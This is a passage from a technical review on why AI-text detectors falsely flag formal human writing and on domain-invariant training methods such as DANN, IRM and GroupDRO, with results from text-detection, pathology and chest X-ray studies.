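A detector that relies on typicality should flag more human writing when that writing is polished and conventional. Smirnov set an ELECTRA detector's threshold so that it caught 90% of AI texts, then measured how much human writing it flagged:

| Human writing | Share flagged |
|---|---:|
| Formal essays by native speakers | 8.0% |
| Academic papers | 7.1% |
| News articles | 0.8% |
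| Informal Reddit answers | 0.5% |
| Essays by learners of English | about 0.1% |
| Transcripts of African American English | about 0.1% |

The essays come from Ghostbuster, an earlier collection made for testing detectors. These rates depend on the threshold and the detector. When Smirnov set the threshold of eight detectors so that each flagged 5% of informal human writing, the four strongest flagged between 71% and 98% of the formal essays, and the other four flagged between 2% and 12%.

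In a direct comparison, the detector that transferred better was also more biased against formal writers. A probe trained on a few examples, using a frozen network, had an AUROC of 0.91 on new generators, compared with 0.83 for the fine-tuned detector. But when the human texts were formal essays, the probe's AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.97 for the fine-tuned detector. A developer who chose between them by testing on held-out generators would have picked the one that is worse at distinguishing formal human writing from AI text.

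Besides typicality, the training data could cause false positives. Smirnov trained a simple classifier on short sequences of characters, and it flagged 90% of *New York Times* articles without access to a language model's predictions. Baidya and colleagues found that about 69% of the distinct questions in HC3 come from a Reddit forum for plain-language explanations, so most of its human answers are informal. A classifier trained mainly on such data can learn to associate informal writing with human authors, using almost any set of features.

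### Matching texts for typicality

To test the role of typicality, Smirnov compared AI and human texts that were equally typical. The detector's AUROC on new generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58, while in-distribution detection stayed at 0.99. This suggests that the detector relied mainly on typicality to recognise text from new generators.

The size of this fall can be hard to judge from AUROC. If the scores of both classes were normally distributed with the same spread, their means would be 1.47 standard deviations apart at an AUROC of 0.85 and 0.29 apart at 0.58, a loss of about four-fifths of the separation.

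In-distribution detection was unaffected, so the matched texts could still be classified. This control matters because matching keeps the human texts that most resemble AI output and the AI texts that most resemble human writing, which could make them harder for any detector. However, the detector could still use the residual on generators it knew, so the control doesn't rule out that matching also removed other cues that transfer.

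Formality is the most likely such cue. In Smirnov's three networks, the typicality direction is close to one computed from pairs of formal and informal texts, with cosines of 0.80, 0.84 and 0.99, so matching texts on one largely matches them on the other. In the Chinese experiment, matching formal and informal human texts on the network's internal direction removed 88.5% of the difference in how often the detector flagged them, while matching on predictability, as measured by a separate language model, removed only 0.7%. The internal direction clearly matters, but predictability may describe it only loosely.

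Transfer also did not collapse in Chinese or in Python code, where several cues could separate the new generator's text from human work. Smirnov's evidence that transfer depends on a single direction is therefore limited to English prose.

### Attempts to remove the bias

Smirnov used gradient reversal to train the network not to use the direction suspected of causing the bias, and the detector's score on new generators fell from 0.76 to 0.16. It is unclear from the paper whether these figures are AUROCs or true-positive rates, but 0.16 on either measure would make the detector useless on new generators.

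The paper also does not state what the adversary was trained to predict. It lists gradient reversal among the penalties that remove typicality, which suggests that the adversary predicted typicality or something close to it. In ordinary DANN, the adversary predicts the domain, which here would be the generator. Smirnov found that typicality identified which generator wrote a text at only 1.4 to 1.5 times the chance rate, no better than a random direction, while the full representation did so at more than six times the chance rate. Training against an adversary that predicted the generator would therefore do little to remove typicality. It would mainly affect the generator-specific information that fails to transfer anyway. The fall to 0.16 shows what can happen when training suppresses the feature that transfer depends on, but it is not a test of domain-adversarial training across generators.

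Formal and informal human writing differ in typicality, so training against an adversary that predicts genre would push the classifier to remove information about typicality from its features.

Linear erasure had the opposite result. LEACE changes a representation as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from recovering a chosen property. After erasure, the detector still transferred to new generators and still over-flagged formal writing. If typicality accounts for both the transfer and the bias, the simplest explanation is that the representation still encoded typicality in a nonlinear form that the rest of the network could use.

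IRM, V-REx and CORAL, which encourage stability across domains in different ways, failed differently on the three architectures. However, IRM has worked on text in other circumstances. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested it on text classification with three kinds of artificial shortcut, and it rejected them even when the training environments differed only a little. They add that learning meaningful features requires careful tuning of the penalty. Typicality is harder to remove because it predicts the label in a similar way for many generators, so a method that keeps stable cues is likely to keep it when the training environments are generators.

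Several other repairs also failed. A penalty that pushed the detector away from the formality direction had no effect, and removing formality directions one after another worked no better than removing random ones. A second adversarial penalty, applied to features of the text, raised the share of *New York Times* articles flagged to between 46% and 60%. Combining eight detectors didn't help. At a threshold that caught 90% of AI texts, the better of two combinations flagged 17.8% of formal human texts, while the best single detector flagged 7.6%.

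One repair did work for a known generator. It changes the representation after training by subtracting a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its typicality:

$$h'(x)=h(x)-\varepsilon\,\big(h(x)\cdot d\big)\,d$$

With $\varepsilon=0.7$, the ELECTRA detector flagged 19.5% of *New York Times* articles as AI-written instead of 33.5%, and still detected 99.4% of ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT's answers were part of the training data, so the detector could use what it had learned about that generator. The share of *Times* articles flagged fell by 7.7 points with DeBERTa but rose by 7.9 points with RoBERTa.

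### What the no-go argument proves

Smirnov argues that these failures reflect a general conflict between transferring to new generators and treating formal writers fairly. Part of the argument is a proof about recalibration, which means changing how a detector converts its score into a decision without changing the score itself or using information about who wrote the text. The proof needs two premises:

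- The chance that the detector flags a human text depends only on the text's typicality and never falls as typicality rises.
- At every threshold, a larger share of formal texts than of informal ones lies above it.

A detector flags a human text of typicality $\tau$ with probability $a(\tau)$, and its false-positive rate for a group is the average of $a(\tau)$ over that group. Because $a$ never decreases as $\tau$ increases, the detector is equivalent to one that chooses a threshold on $\tau$ at random. Each threshold flags a larger share of formal texts than of informal ones, so the formal group has a higher false-positive rate. The rates can be equal only if $a$ is constant, in which case flagging does not depend on the text.

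Suppose that typicality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and that the averages are 0 for informal human writing, 1 for formal human writing and 2 for AI text.

| AI texts caught | Formal human texts flagged | Informal human texts flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 61% | 24% |
| 50% | 16% | 2% |

Raising the threshold protects both groups but misses more AI text, and no threshold treats the groups equally.

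The proof is sound, but its first premise is empirical. A single direction reproduces at least 99% of the detectors' AUROC in distribution. Smirnov needed three to ten directions to describe the decision out of distribution, so the premise is weakest on text unlike the training data.

The broader claim is that no training method can produce a detector that both transfers and avoids wrongly flagging formal writers. This claim also depends on the observation that every feature other than typicality transfers poorly. Smirnov measured this for particular networks and generators, and acknowledges that the general claim is not a theorem. A new training method could in principle find a feature that these detectors lack.

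Smirnov also reports exceptions. Adding a few dozen formal human texts to the training data removed the bias of the frozen-network probe on all three architectures without reducing transfer. The pretrained representations therefore already contained information that transfers without penalising those formal writers, but the probe had lacked examples showing that it mattered. This limits the no-go claim considerably, although the fix has to cover every group of writers. In another experiment, adding labels only for learners' essays raised the share of native speakers' formal essays flagged from 68% to 72%.

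The other exception is a larger model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 fine-tuned with a low-rank adapter. At its default threshold, it flagged 61% of *New York Times* articles. Raising the threshold reduced this to 16% while still catching 90% of AI texts. Smirnov's explanation is that the first premise doesn't hold for this model, because its decision direction is almost at right angles to typicality. Even if the premise held, the result wouldn't contradict the proof, which shows only that recalibration cannot make the rates equal. The model flagged none of HC3's informal answers at either threshold, so the rates still differed.

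Frequent false alarms appear to be avoidable in practice. Epoch AI tested several commercial detectors on 495 human passages of roughly 500 words, and only one detector flagged any of them as AI text. The detectors missed a substantial share of AI text that imitated a given style, especially in scientific writing. Their training data and methods are not public, so it is unclear how they avoided the bias. Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues found considerable false-positive rates on real-world text, and the detectors they tested flagged liberal political writing more often than conservative writing. Formality is therefore unlikely to explain every difference between groups of writers.

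### Whether typicality is a shortcut

Typicality usually behaves like a core feature when only the generator changes between training and use, but it behaves like a shortcut when the kind of human writing changes.

Suppose half of all texts are AI-written. Under the bell curves above, a text with a typicality of 2 then has an 88% probability of being AI-written if the human texts are informal, and 62% if they are formal. The AI texts are the same in both cases, but the relation between typicality and the label changes because the human texts differ.

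In real data the relation can reverse. On EvoBench, another collection of AI and human texts, typicality in the pretrained networks had an AUROC between 0.30 and 0.34, so the human texts were usually more typical. Typicality was also no better than chance, and often worse, at separating *New York Times* articles from the output of 2025 commercial models. It is therefore not a reliable core feature even across generators.

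The likelihood ratio explains why a useful cue can cause this harm. The best possible detector compares how probable a text is as AI output with how probable it is as human writing:

$$\ln\frac{p(x\mid \text{AI})}{p(x\mid \text{human})}=\ln p(x\mid \text{AI})-\ln p(x\mid \text{human})$$

A conventional, well-edited essay is fairly probable under both, so the two terms partly cancel. A detector that relies on predictability alone uses roughly the first term and omits the second. When Smirnov restored the second term by training a language model on human text, the AUROC for separating AI text from formal essays rose from 0.805 to 0.907. Smirnov thinks this change makes the detector fairer but worse at detecting new generators, and is therefore consistent with the no-go claim.

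### Transfer across domains and generators in other studies

In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on each of four benchmarks and tested each detector on all four. Their results confirm that fine-tuned detectors transfer poorly, and weakly suggest that new domains reduce detection more than new generators do. The table shows the share of AI texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

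| Trained on | IntelLabs (peer reviews) | MAGE (mixed genres) | FAID (academic writing) | MIRAGE (mixed genres) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IntelLabs | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

The detector trained on MIRAGE had an AUROC of 0.920 on FAID but caught only 4.2% of the AI texts in FAID at this threshold, because some human texts received extremely high scores. Shen and colleagues identify this as a general failure in which the detectors confidently label human writing from unfamiliar domains as AI-written. Over-reliance on typicality would produce the same kind of error, but they did not test for it.

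On FAID, a detector that sorted texts into human, AI and mixed was 93.7% accurate in distribution and 92.7% accurate on a new generator, but only 72.7% accurate on a new domain. Further fine-tuning on labelled examples from the new domain raised accuracy there to 91.5%. Pooling several benchmarks for training helped less, and left accuracy on a new benchmark well below the in-distribution level.

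Qing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *C-ReD*, likewise report that detectors of Chinese text transfer well to new generators. They trained detectors on five domains and seven generators, then tested them on two other generators and on a separate collection of Traditional Chinese news. Baidya and colleagues, however, found that none of the detectors they tested was robust to changes in both generator and domain, although the five networks they fine-tuned all reached an AUROC of at least 0.994 in distribution. They had matched human and AI answers for length so that their detectors could not use length as a shortcut.

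Simple linguistic features can transfer about as well as a fine-tuned network. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez et al., 2026) compared a linear classifier trained on 284 features, such as vocabulary, grammar and emotional tone, with Longformer, a fine-tuned network that can read long texts.

| Test data | Linguistic features, AUROC | Longformer, AUROC | Linguistic features, F1 | Longformer, F1 |
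|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| In distribution | 0.969 | 0.985 | 0.832 | 0.907 |
| New domains and new generators | 0.883 | 0.892 | 0.811 | 0.703 |

The two detectors ranked new texts almost equally well, but the linear classifier's threshold carried over better. Its F1 score fell to 0.602 in harder tests that each held out one domain and one family of generators. When only the domain or the generators were new, new generators reduced its performance slightly more than new domains did, in contrast to the FAID results. Lexical richness, the variety of words in a text, was the only group of features whose removal consistently hurt performance on new families of generators. Varied wording is probably less predictable, so this signal may overlap with typicality, but El Attar and colleagues did not measure whether it penalises formal writers.

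Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, found no single feature that explains transfer. They measured how 80 linguistic features differed between training and test data and correlated these differences with accuracy. Correlations exceeded 0.7 in some settings, but the important features changed with the detector and the test. With 80 features, about four would pass a 0.05 significance threshold by chance in each setting.

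Apart from the mixed class in FAID, all of these tests treat a text as having one kind of author. *C-HAT-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains Chinese texts in which models filled in, rewrote or worked from human writing. Detectors' average AUROC was 12.0% lower on these texts than on ordinary AI continuations of a human opening. How well detectors transferred between two forms of collaboration also depended on which one they were trained on. The way people use a generator is therefore a further source of domain shift, even when the generator and the subject stay the same.

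## When domain-invariant objectives help

Domain-adversarial training kept the shortcut in the running example because $s$ was $+1$ equally often in domains A and B. If $s = +1$ is more or less common in the target domain than in the source, the same objective can remove the shortcut.

### A target where alignment removes the shortcut

Suppose every input in a new target domain, D, follows a fixed template that makes $s=+1$ whatever the label. The classes are still balanced, and $c$ still agrees with the label 85% of the time. The best predictor for A follows $s$, so it predicts $+1$ for every input in D and is right 50% of the time.

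This time the domain classifier can distinguish the domains using $s$ alone. Any input with $s=-1$ must come from A, which is enough for 75% accuracy. A network can again discard information by merging some of the four values of $(c,s)$, but the result is exactly invariant only if it keeps $c$ alone or keeps nothing. Keeping $c$ alone gives the lower label loss.

| Representation | Label loss in A | Domain loss | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in D |
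|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both cues | 0.14 | 0.88 | 95% | 50% |
| $s$ only | 0.20 | 0.95 | 95% | 50% |
| Whether both cues are $+1$ | 0.28 | 1.38 | 90% | 85% |
| $c$ only | 0.42 | 1.39 | 85% | 85% |
| Neither | 0.69 | 1.39 | 50% | 50% |

Training can help without reaching exact invariance. For any adversarial weight $\lambda$ between about 0.32 and 16, the best possible merge is the one in the third row, which answers $+1$ only when both cues are $+1$. Since $s$ is always $+1$ in D, this rule gives the same answers there as following $c$, and target accuracy rises from 50% to 85%.

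This result depended on several conditions. The shortcut's frequency changed between domains, so it carried information about the domain, while the core cue was $+1$ half the time in both and carried none. The core cue's frequency matched because of the class frequencies. If only 10% of D were positive, $c$ would be $+1$ in 22% of D and 50% of A, and exact alignment would leave neither cue. A also contained every combination of cues that occurs in D, so the source labels gave the network some guidance on every target input.

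Unlabelled data from D still cannot confirm that $c$ predicts the label there, but the risk is smaller than in B. Because $s$ is constant in D, a classifier there can only use $c$ or ignore the input, so alignment doesn't discard a cue that might have worked better.

### Matching the invariance to the causal structure

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, give a more general account of when each kind of invariance is appropriate. They consider factors $Z$, such as the lighting in a clinic, that affect the input but do not cause the label. A hidden common cause $U$ links $Z$ to the label anyway. Domains differ only in the distribution of $U$:

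$$P_e(X,Y)=\int P_0(X,Y,Z\mid U)\,P_e(U)\,dZ\,dU$$

Here $e$ is the domain, and $P_0$ is the same in every domain. Causal relationships therefore stay fixed while the association between $Z$ and the label varies. The core part of the input is the part that would stay the same if $Z$ changed. Wang and Veitch prove that only three families of causal structure fit this description, and that the core part has a different invariance in each.

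In an anti-causal problem, the label causes the input. For example, diabetic eye disease damages blood vessels, which changes a photograph of the retina. Lighting also changes the photograph. Staff at some clinics might leave the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight, which would link lighting to disease there. The vessels of patients with the disease still look the same at every clinic, so the core part of the input, the vessels, has the same distribution within each class across clinics.

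In a confounded-outcome problem, the input influences the label, and a hidden factor affects both. One example is predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful. People who discuss books may write more upbeat reviews than people who discuss electronics, and may also be quicker to call a review helpful. Tone then predicts the label more strongly for some types of product than for others. The core part of the text has the same overall distribution in every domain.

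In the confounded-descendant case, the inputs include both causes and effects of the label. For example, a hospital might predict a disease from many medical tests, some measuring its causes and others its effects, with patient demographics influencing the results. The probability of the disease given its causes stays fixed across domains.

| Structure | What is the same in every domain | Matching method | Does an invariant representation ensure good predictions in a new domain? |
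|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | The core part's distribution within each class | Class-conditional alignment | Yes, apart from the effect of changed class frequencies |
| Confounded outcome | The core part's overall distribution | Marginal alignment, such as DANN or CORAL | Not without further assumptions |
| Confounded descendant | The label's distribution given the core part | IRM | Yes |

The last column assumes that $Z$ does not affect the representation. Passing the matching test supports this assumption but does not prove it, because a representation can satisfy the required equality in the training domains and still contain part of $Z$.

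Requiring the wrong quantity to be equal across domains can make a network rely on a spurious factor it would otherwise ignore. Suppose that $c$ always matches the label, and that positives make up half the source but 10% of the target. A stamp never appears in the source but appears on four in nine of the target's negatives. Ordinary training can produce a classifier that uses only $c$ and makes no errors in either domain. Marginal alignment rules out this classifier because $c$ is $+1$ for 50% of source inputs but 10% of target inputs. It allows the rule "$c$ is $+1$ or there is a stamp", which holds for half the inputs in each domain and makes no errors in the source. In the target, this rule misclassifies every stamped negative, or 40% of all inputs. The problem is anti-causal, and class-conditional alignment with true labels would allow the use of $c$ and rule out the use of the stamp.

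The running example is also anti-causal if we take the label to produce both cues. Marginal alignment is the wrong match for this structure, but it works in D because the classes are balanced, so a feature that is stable within each class is also stable overall. It may even be safer there than class-conditional alignment, which needs predicted labels for the target. The source classifier labels all of D $+1$, so at first there are no predicted negatives to align.

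Class frequencies also matter for IRM. In an anti-causal problem, the best final layer changes with the class frequencies, so usually no single final layer is best in every domain. Weighting the classes equally in each domain removes this obstacle. Wang and Veitch point out that many implementations already do this without mentioning it, and that the coloured digits used to demonstrate IRM are anti-causal. In a simpler version of that example, IRM failed when the class frequencies differed between domains.

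It isn't always obvious which structure a task has. The label on a malicious prompt might record what its author intended, which comes before the text, or how an annotator read it, which comes after. Wang and Veitch also leave open how often real domain shifts fit their description.

### Digit images and broad benchmarks

The experiments that made DANN well known were close to the favourable case. Ganin and colleagues blended handwritten digits with patches of colour photographs to make a target domain, so the background distinguished the domains while the mix of digits stayed the same. DANN raised target accuracy from 52.3% to 76.7%, compared with 96.0% for a network trained on target labels. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 73.9% when the source was photographed house numbers and the target was handwritten digits.

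Broader tests were less encouraging. DomainBed, a 2020 benchmark, compared methods for unseen domains under the same training and selection rules. According to Wang and Veitch, surveys from that period, including DomainBed and WILDS, found that no method consistently beat ordinary training, though many helped on some datasets. They add that many of the benchmark tasks are anti-causal, but that the methods tested on WILDS did not include class-conditional alignment. A later version of WILDS supplied unlabelled data from the target domains, which DANN was designed to use. The six datasets on which Yue and colleagues list DANN below standard training come from that version, so a lack of target data does not explain DANN's poor results on them.

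Both benchmarks mostly tested networks that are now old. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* uses tissue images from several centres to examine how much of the gap between centres a better pretrained network closes and how much still needs an invariance objective. Recent work in pathology comes closest to answering this question.

### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, and large pretrained networks encode these differences. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PathoROB, a benchmark built from 28 types of tissue and 34 medical centres, and found robustness problems in all 20 networks tested. According to a summary by BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, simple classifiers could identify the hospital from the networks' features with 88%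 to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a malignant image as normal because it had associated the image's hospital with healthy tissue.

Pathology networks often use the hospital information they encode, although a network can encode information without using it. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten networks and traced cancer classification errors to images of other classes from the same centre. Staining also changes the images' overall appearance, so a domain classifier can detect it. This makes hospital signatures a better target for alignment than a cue like $s$ in domain B.

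In *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, Zhang (2025) applied gradient reversal to a small network on top of frozen features, using 4,029 breast cancer images from four hospitals. With the pretrained network UNI, the AUROC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.95 to 0.58, while accuracy at distinguishing two cancer types stayed at 93%. Removing most of the detectable hospital information therefore did little harm to the task. But all four hospitals were in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that the classifier works better at a new one. Zhang also doesn't report fitting a fresh classifier to predict the hospital after training. For several networks, hospital accuracy fell to between 18% and 24%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common hospitals. As with Elazar and Goldberg's tweets, the features may still contain the information.

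Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, did measure accuracy at other hospitals. They used class-conditional alignment with a direct penalty instead of an adversary. For each class $k$, the penalty compares weighted averages of the source features $z_i$ and target features $z'_j$ after a fixed transformation $\kappa$ that makes differences in the shape of a distribution visible as differences in its average:

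$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big\lVert\sum_i a_{ik}\,\kappa(z_i)-\sum_j b_{jk}\,\kappa(z'_j)\Big\rVert^2$$

The weights $a_{ik}$ come from the source labels and $b_{jk}$ from the classifier's predictions for the target. Vardi and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on two pretrained pathology networks, UNI and CONCH, using 300 labelled images from one hospital and 300 unlabelled images from another. The tasks were to distinguish two types of lung cancer and two types of kidney cancer. The first row below gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on the unadapted network, averaged over classes and pairs of hospitals. The other rows give the change in accuracy after alignment, in percentage points.

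| | UNI, lung | UNI, kidney | CONCH, lung | CONCH, kidney |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy at the target hospital before alignment | 78.8% | 93.3% | 76.2% | 86.0% |
| Gain on the unlabelled images used in training | 6.0 | 3.2 | 8.1 | 10.8 |
| Gain on new images from the same hospital | 5.3 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Gain when target classes are split 70% to 30% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 6.2 |

Alignment helped in 93% of the pairs. Predicted labels were probably safe to use because the original classifier was already right on most target images, whereas in domain B it did no better than chance. The classes were balanced in the main experiment. Uneven classes reduced the gain in every column, which is consistent with the label-shift bounds.

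The comparison does not include a network fine-tuned on the source labels without the alignment penalty. The baseline is a linear classifier on a frozen network, so part of the gain may come from fine-tuning alone. Applying the penalty to a small network on top of frozen UNI features raised lung accuracy from 78.8% to 83.9%, close to the 84.9% reached with adapters. Fine-tuning the pretrained network was therefore not essential, but this version also trained extra layers and does not separate their effect from the penalty's.

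Vardi and colleagues aligned four labelled source hospitals with one another to improve performance on hospitals absent from training. The gain on lung cancer was only 2.2 points for UNI and 2.0 for CONCH. A smaller gain is consistent with Sicilia and colleagues' bound for unseen domains.

Networks can encode less hospital information and also predict better across many tasks. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten pathology networks to be less sensitive to scanners and staining. The average PathoROB robustness index, which measures how far an image's nearest neighbours share its biology instead of its hospital, rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and all ten networks improved. Average performance on 63 slide-level tasks also rose, from 54.9 to 56.6.

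The change carried over to hospitals not used in fine-tuning. On lymph-node images from five such hospitals, a network called Phikon-v2 grouped images by hospital before fine-tuning, with no relation to whether they contained cancer. After it, the network grouped them by whether they contained cancer, with almost no relation to the hospital. The older Phikon improved much less on the same images, with an index that rose from 0.01 to only 0.24. These results are for a whole fine-tuning recipe, so we can't tell from them how much an explicit invariance objective contributes.

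Better pretraining also seems to close some of the gap, as it may have for the frozen network Galstyan and colleagues tested. In the PathoROB comparison, larger networks trained on more varied data and networks trained on both images and text reports were among the most robust. A developer should therefore try a stronger pretrained network before adding an alignment penalty to a weaker one.

### Removing a known attribute

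In medical imaging, researchers often train the adversary to predict a patient's sex, age or race instead of the hospital. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections. They measured fairness as the difference in error rates between groups, such as how much more often a classifier missed a disease in younger patients than in older ones.

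On new X-rays from Boston, DANN removed fairness gaps with little loss of AUROC. For enlarged hearts, standard training left a 20-point gap in the rate of missed cases between the youngest and oldest adults, and DANN was one of the methods that closed it. However, fairness in Boston did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of finding and attribute, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.98 (for fluid around the lungs and age) to $-0.50$ (for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race). It was negative in five combinations and only weakly positive in three more.

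Yang and colleagues compared the fairness gap of each method's chosen network with that of the fairest network available in 42 external tests, and DANN still had the smallest average excess of the six methods. Choosing the network that encoded least about the attribute also gave fairer results elsewhere than choosing the one that was fairest in Boston. The $p$-values for these comparisons are as small as $10^{-117}$, but they appear to come from comparing 1,000 resamples of the same 42 tests, which greatly overstates the certainty. The comparisons also measure fairness, and equal error rates across groups do not imply accurate diagnoses.

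Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, measured diagnostic performance directly. They made a patient's sex match the diagnosis in 95% of the training X-rays and reversed this link in the test set. In a second experiment, they used retinal scans, with an artificial filter in place of sex. The table gives AUROC on the reversed test sets.

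| Method | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Adversary that predicts the shortcut | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Sampling all combinations equally | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.92 |

The adversary helped on both datasets, but equal sampling was far better on the X-rays and about as good on the scans. Results on the scans varied by several points between training runs. Both methods require labels for the shortcut, so a developer who can train the adversary can also rebalance the data.

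Class frequencies help to explain the weak result on X-rays. In the training data, about 95% of patients of one sex had the diagnosis, compared with 5% of the other. Under exact invariance, the error rates for the two sexes would sum to at least 0.90, so a network that fits its training labels must have features that carry information about sex. The adversary left much of this information in place, since a simple classifier could still recover sex from the features with 69% accuracy, compared with 85% after standard training. Equal sampling removes the conflict between fitting the labels and making the features invariant to sex. It is therefore harder to explain why adding the adversary to equal sampling lowered the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.72, though the results again varied considerably between runs.

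### Text whose topic changes

A classifier that judges a text's style or genre should ignore the text's subject, but many classifiers don't. *BERT Goes Off-Topic* (Roussinov and Sharoff) found that a genre classifier trained on political texts often fails on texts of the same genre about sport or medicine. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina) found that more capable models, such as GPT-4, can have the same weakness when given a few labelled examples in the prompt. Their accuracy fell significantly when the examples were about one subject, such as travel, and the test texts were about another, such as history.

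Lepekhin, Sharoff and Makarov (2026), in *Adversarial Training and Contrastive Loss*, tested a remedy on two related tasks, predicting the star rating of an Amazon review and predicting the education of a text's author. The reviews came from 24 product categories. Each training set took 75% of its texts from one category and 25% from another on which a BERT classifier had done badly. An adversary tried to predict the category. The researchers scored the classifiers by how well the predicted ratings agreed with the true ones, penalizing larger mistakes more.

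Adversarial training improved this score for 15 of the 24 categories. If it had no effect and each category had an independent 50% chance of improving, 15 or more would improve about 15% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that it helps. A different method, which pulls together the representations of reviews with similar ratings but different categories, improved the score for 19. Combining the two methods gave better scores than either alone.

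A more informative experiment varied the share of book reviews in the training data and repeated the training with ten random seeds. Adversarial training gave a statistically significant improvement when the share was 67%, 70% or 80%, but not when it was 90% or more. Lepekhin and colleagues suggest that at these higher shares the adversary learns to predict "books" almost always, which leaves little useful gradient to reverse. The evenly split batches that Ganin and colleagues used avoid this problem. When the training data covered only one topic, adversarial training did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning or slightly worse.

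The adversary's weight also mattered. A weight of about 0.05 worked best for the ratings and 0.2 for education, while weights above 0.5 tended to reduce performance. Lepekhin and Sharoff, in *Domain_adaptation at SemEval-2025 Task 11*, trained an adversary to predict text length rather than topic and reported better recognition of emotions in short texts and in languages with little training data.

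### Conditions to check before and after training

Most of these successes involve domains that differ visibly in a nuisance factor such as background, staining or topic, while each class has a similar frequency and meaning across domains. A developer can check much of this in advance.

Confirming that alignment helped takes more labelled target examples than detecting a large failure does. If two classifiers disagree on 15% of inputs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 4 points with 100 labelled examples and 1.2 points with 1,000. Many of the gains on pathology images were between 2 and 6 points, too small to establish with 100 examples.

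| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The shortcut changes in a way that the objective can detect | For marginal alignment, compare how often the suspected cue occurs in each domain. For class-conditional alignment or IRM, compare its link to the label across labelled domains. |
| The core feature passes the same test | Work out how the inputs and labels arise, and choose the matching form of invariance. If people can measure a core feature directly, compare it across domains. |
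| Class frequencies match, or a correction is possible | Use past records or a small labelled sample from the target. The source classifier's predictions are a poor guide if it follows a shortcut. |
| Every class occurs in every domain | Count the labels in each source. Collections with a single class fail immediately. |
| The source covers the target | Look for target inputs with no close match among the source inputs in a frozen pretrained representation. A close match can still have a different label. |
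| Predicted target labels are mostly right (for class-conditional alignment) | Label a random sample from each predicted class. |
| The adversary sees enough of each domain | Balance the domains within each batch, and check that the adversary doesn't always give the same answer. |
| Training removed the domain information | Freeze the representation and fit a new domain classifier to it. |
| Alignment caused the improvement | On labelled target data, compare the result with the same network trained at $\lambda=0$, with rebalanced training data, and with a stronger pretrained network. |

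## Methods that use other information about the shortcut

A domain label helps only when the shortcut and the core feature behave differently across the domains. Marginal alignment could not distinguish $s$ from $c$ in domains A and B. A developer who has the value of $s$ for each training example can instead use data from A alone to train a classifier that relies on $c$.

### Labels for the shortcut

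Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced Waterbirds, proposed the best-known way to use such labels. Their method, GroupDRO, divides the training data into groups $g$ by label and shortcut value, and minimises the highest average loss in any group:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\mid g\big]$$

During training, the algorithm raises the weight of groups with a high loss, so they have more influence on later updates. In domain A, a positive weight on $s$ lowers the loss for groups where $s$ agrees with the label and raises it for groups where $s$ conflicts with the label. The highest group loss is therefore smallest when $s$ has no weight, which gives the same classifier as training on balanced groups.

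Sagawa and colleagues found that GroupDRO needs strong regularisation or early stopping. A network that memorises its training data has almost no loss in any group, which leaves the method nothing to correct.

Later comparisons confirm that group labels help, but the effect of the objective is often hard to separate from the effect of the sampling. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, compared several methods on a version of Waterbirds with different group proportions in each training environment. Worst-group accuracy was 23.7% for standard training, 85.4% for DANN, 86.0% for GroupDRO, and about 85% for IRM and CORAL. Standard training sampled examples at random, while the other methods sampled environments or groups equally, so the sampling probably explains much of the gain. On the hard version of Spawrious, which pairs dog breeds with misleading backgrounds,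 DANN scored 55.4% and standard training 54.9%.

Results also depend on how the groups are chosen. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reprints older benchmark figures for DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and other kinds of picture. GroupDRO scored 33.3%, compared with 38.3% for DANN and 40.9% for standard training. The groups were whole domains, so GroupDRO concentrated on the hardest kind of picture, which has little to do with any particular shortcut. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) also reports that some groupings lower worst-group accuracy.

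*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that groups shrink quickly as the number of shortcuts grows. If each shortcut independently matches the label 95% of the time, 10,000 examples include about 25 that contradict two shortcuts at once and about one that contradicts three. Giving that one example a large weight mostly encourages the network to memorise it.

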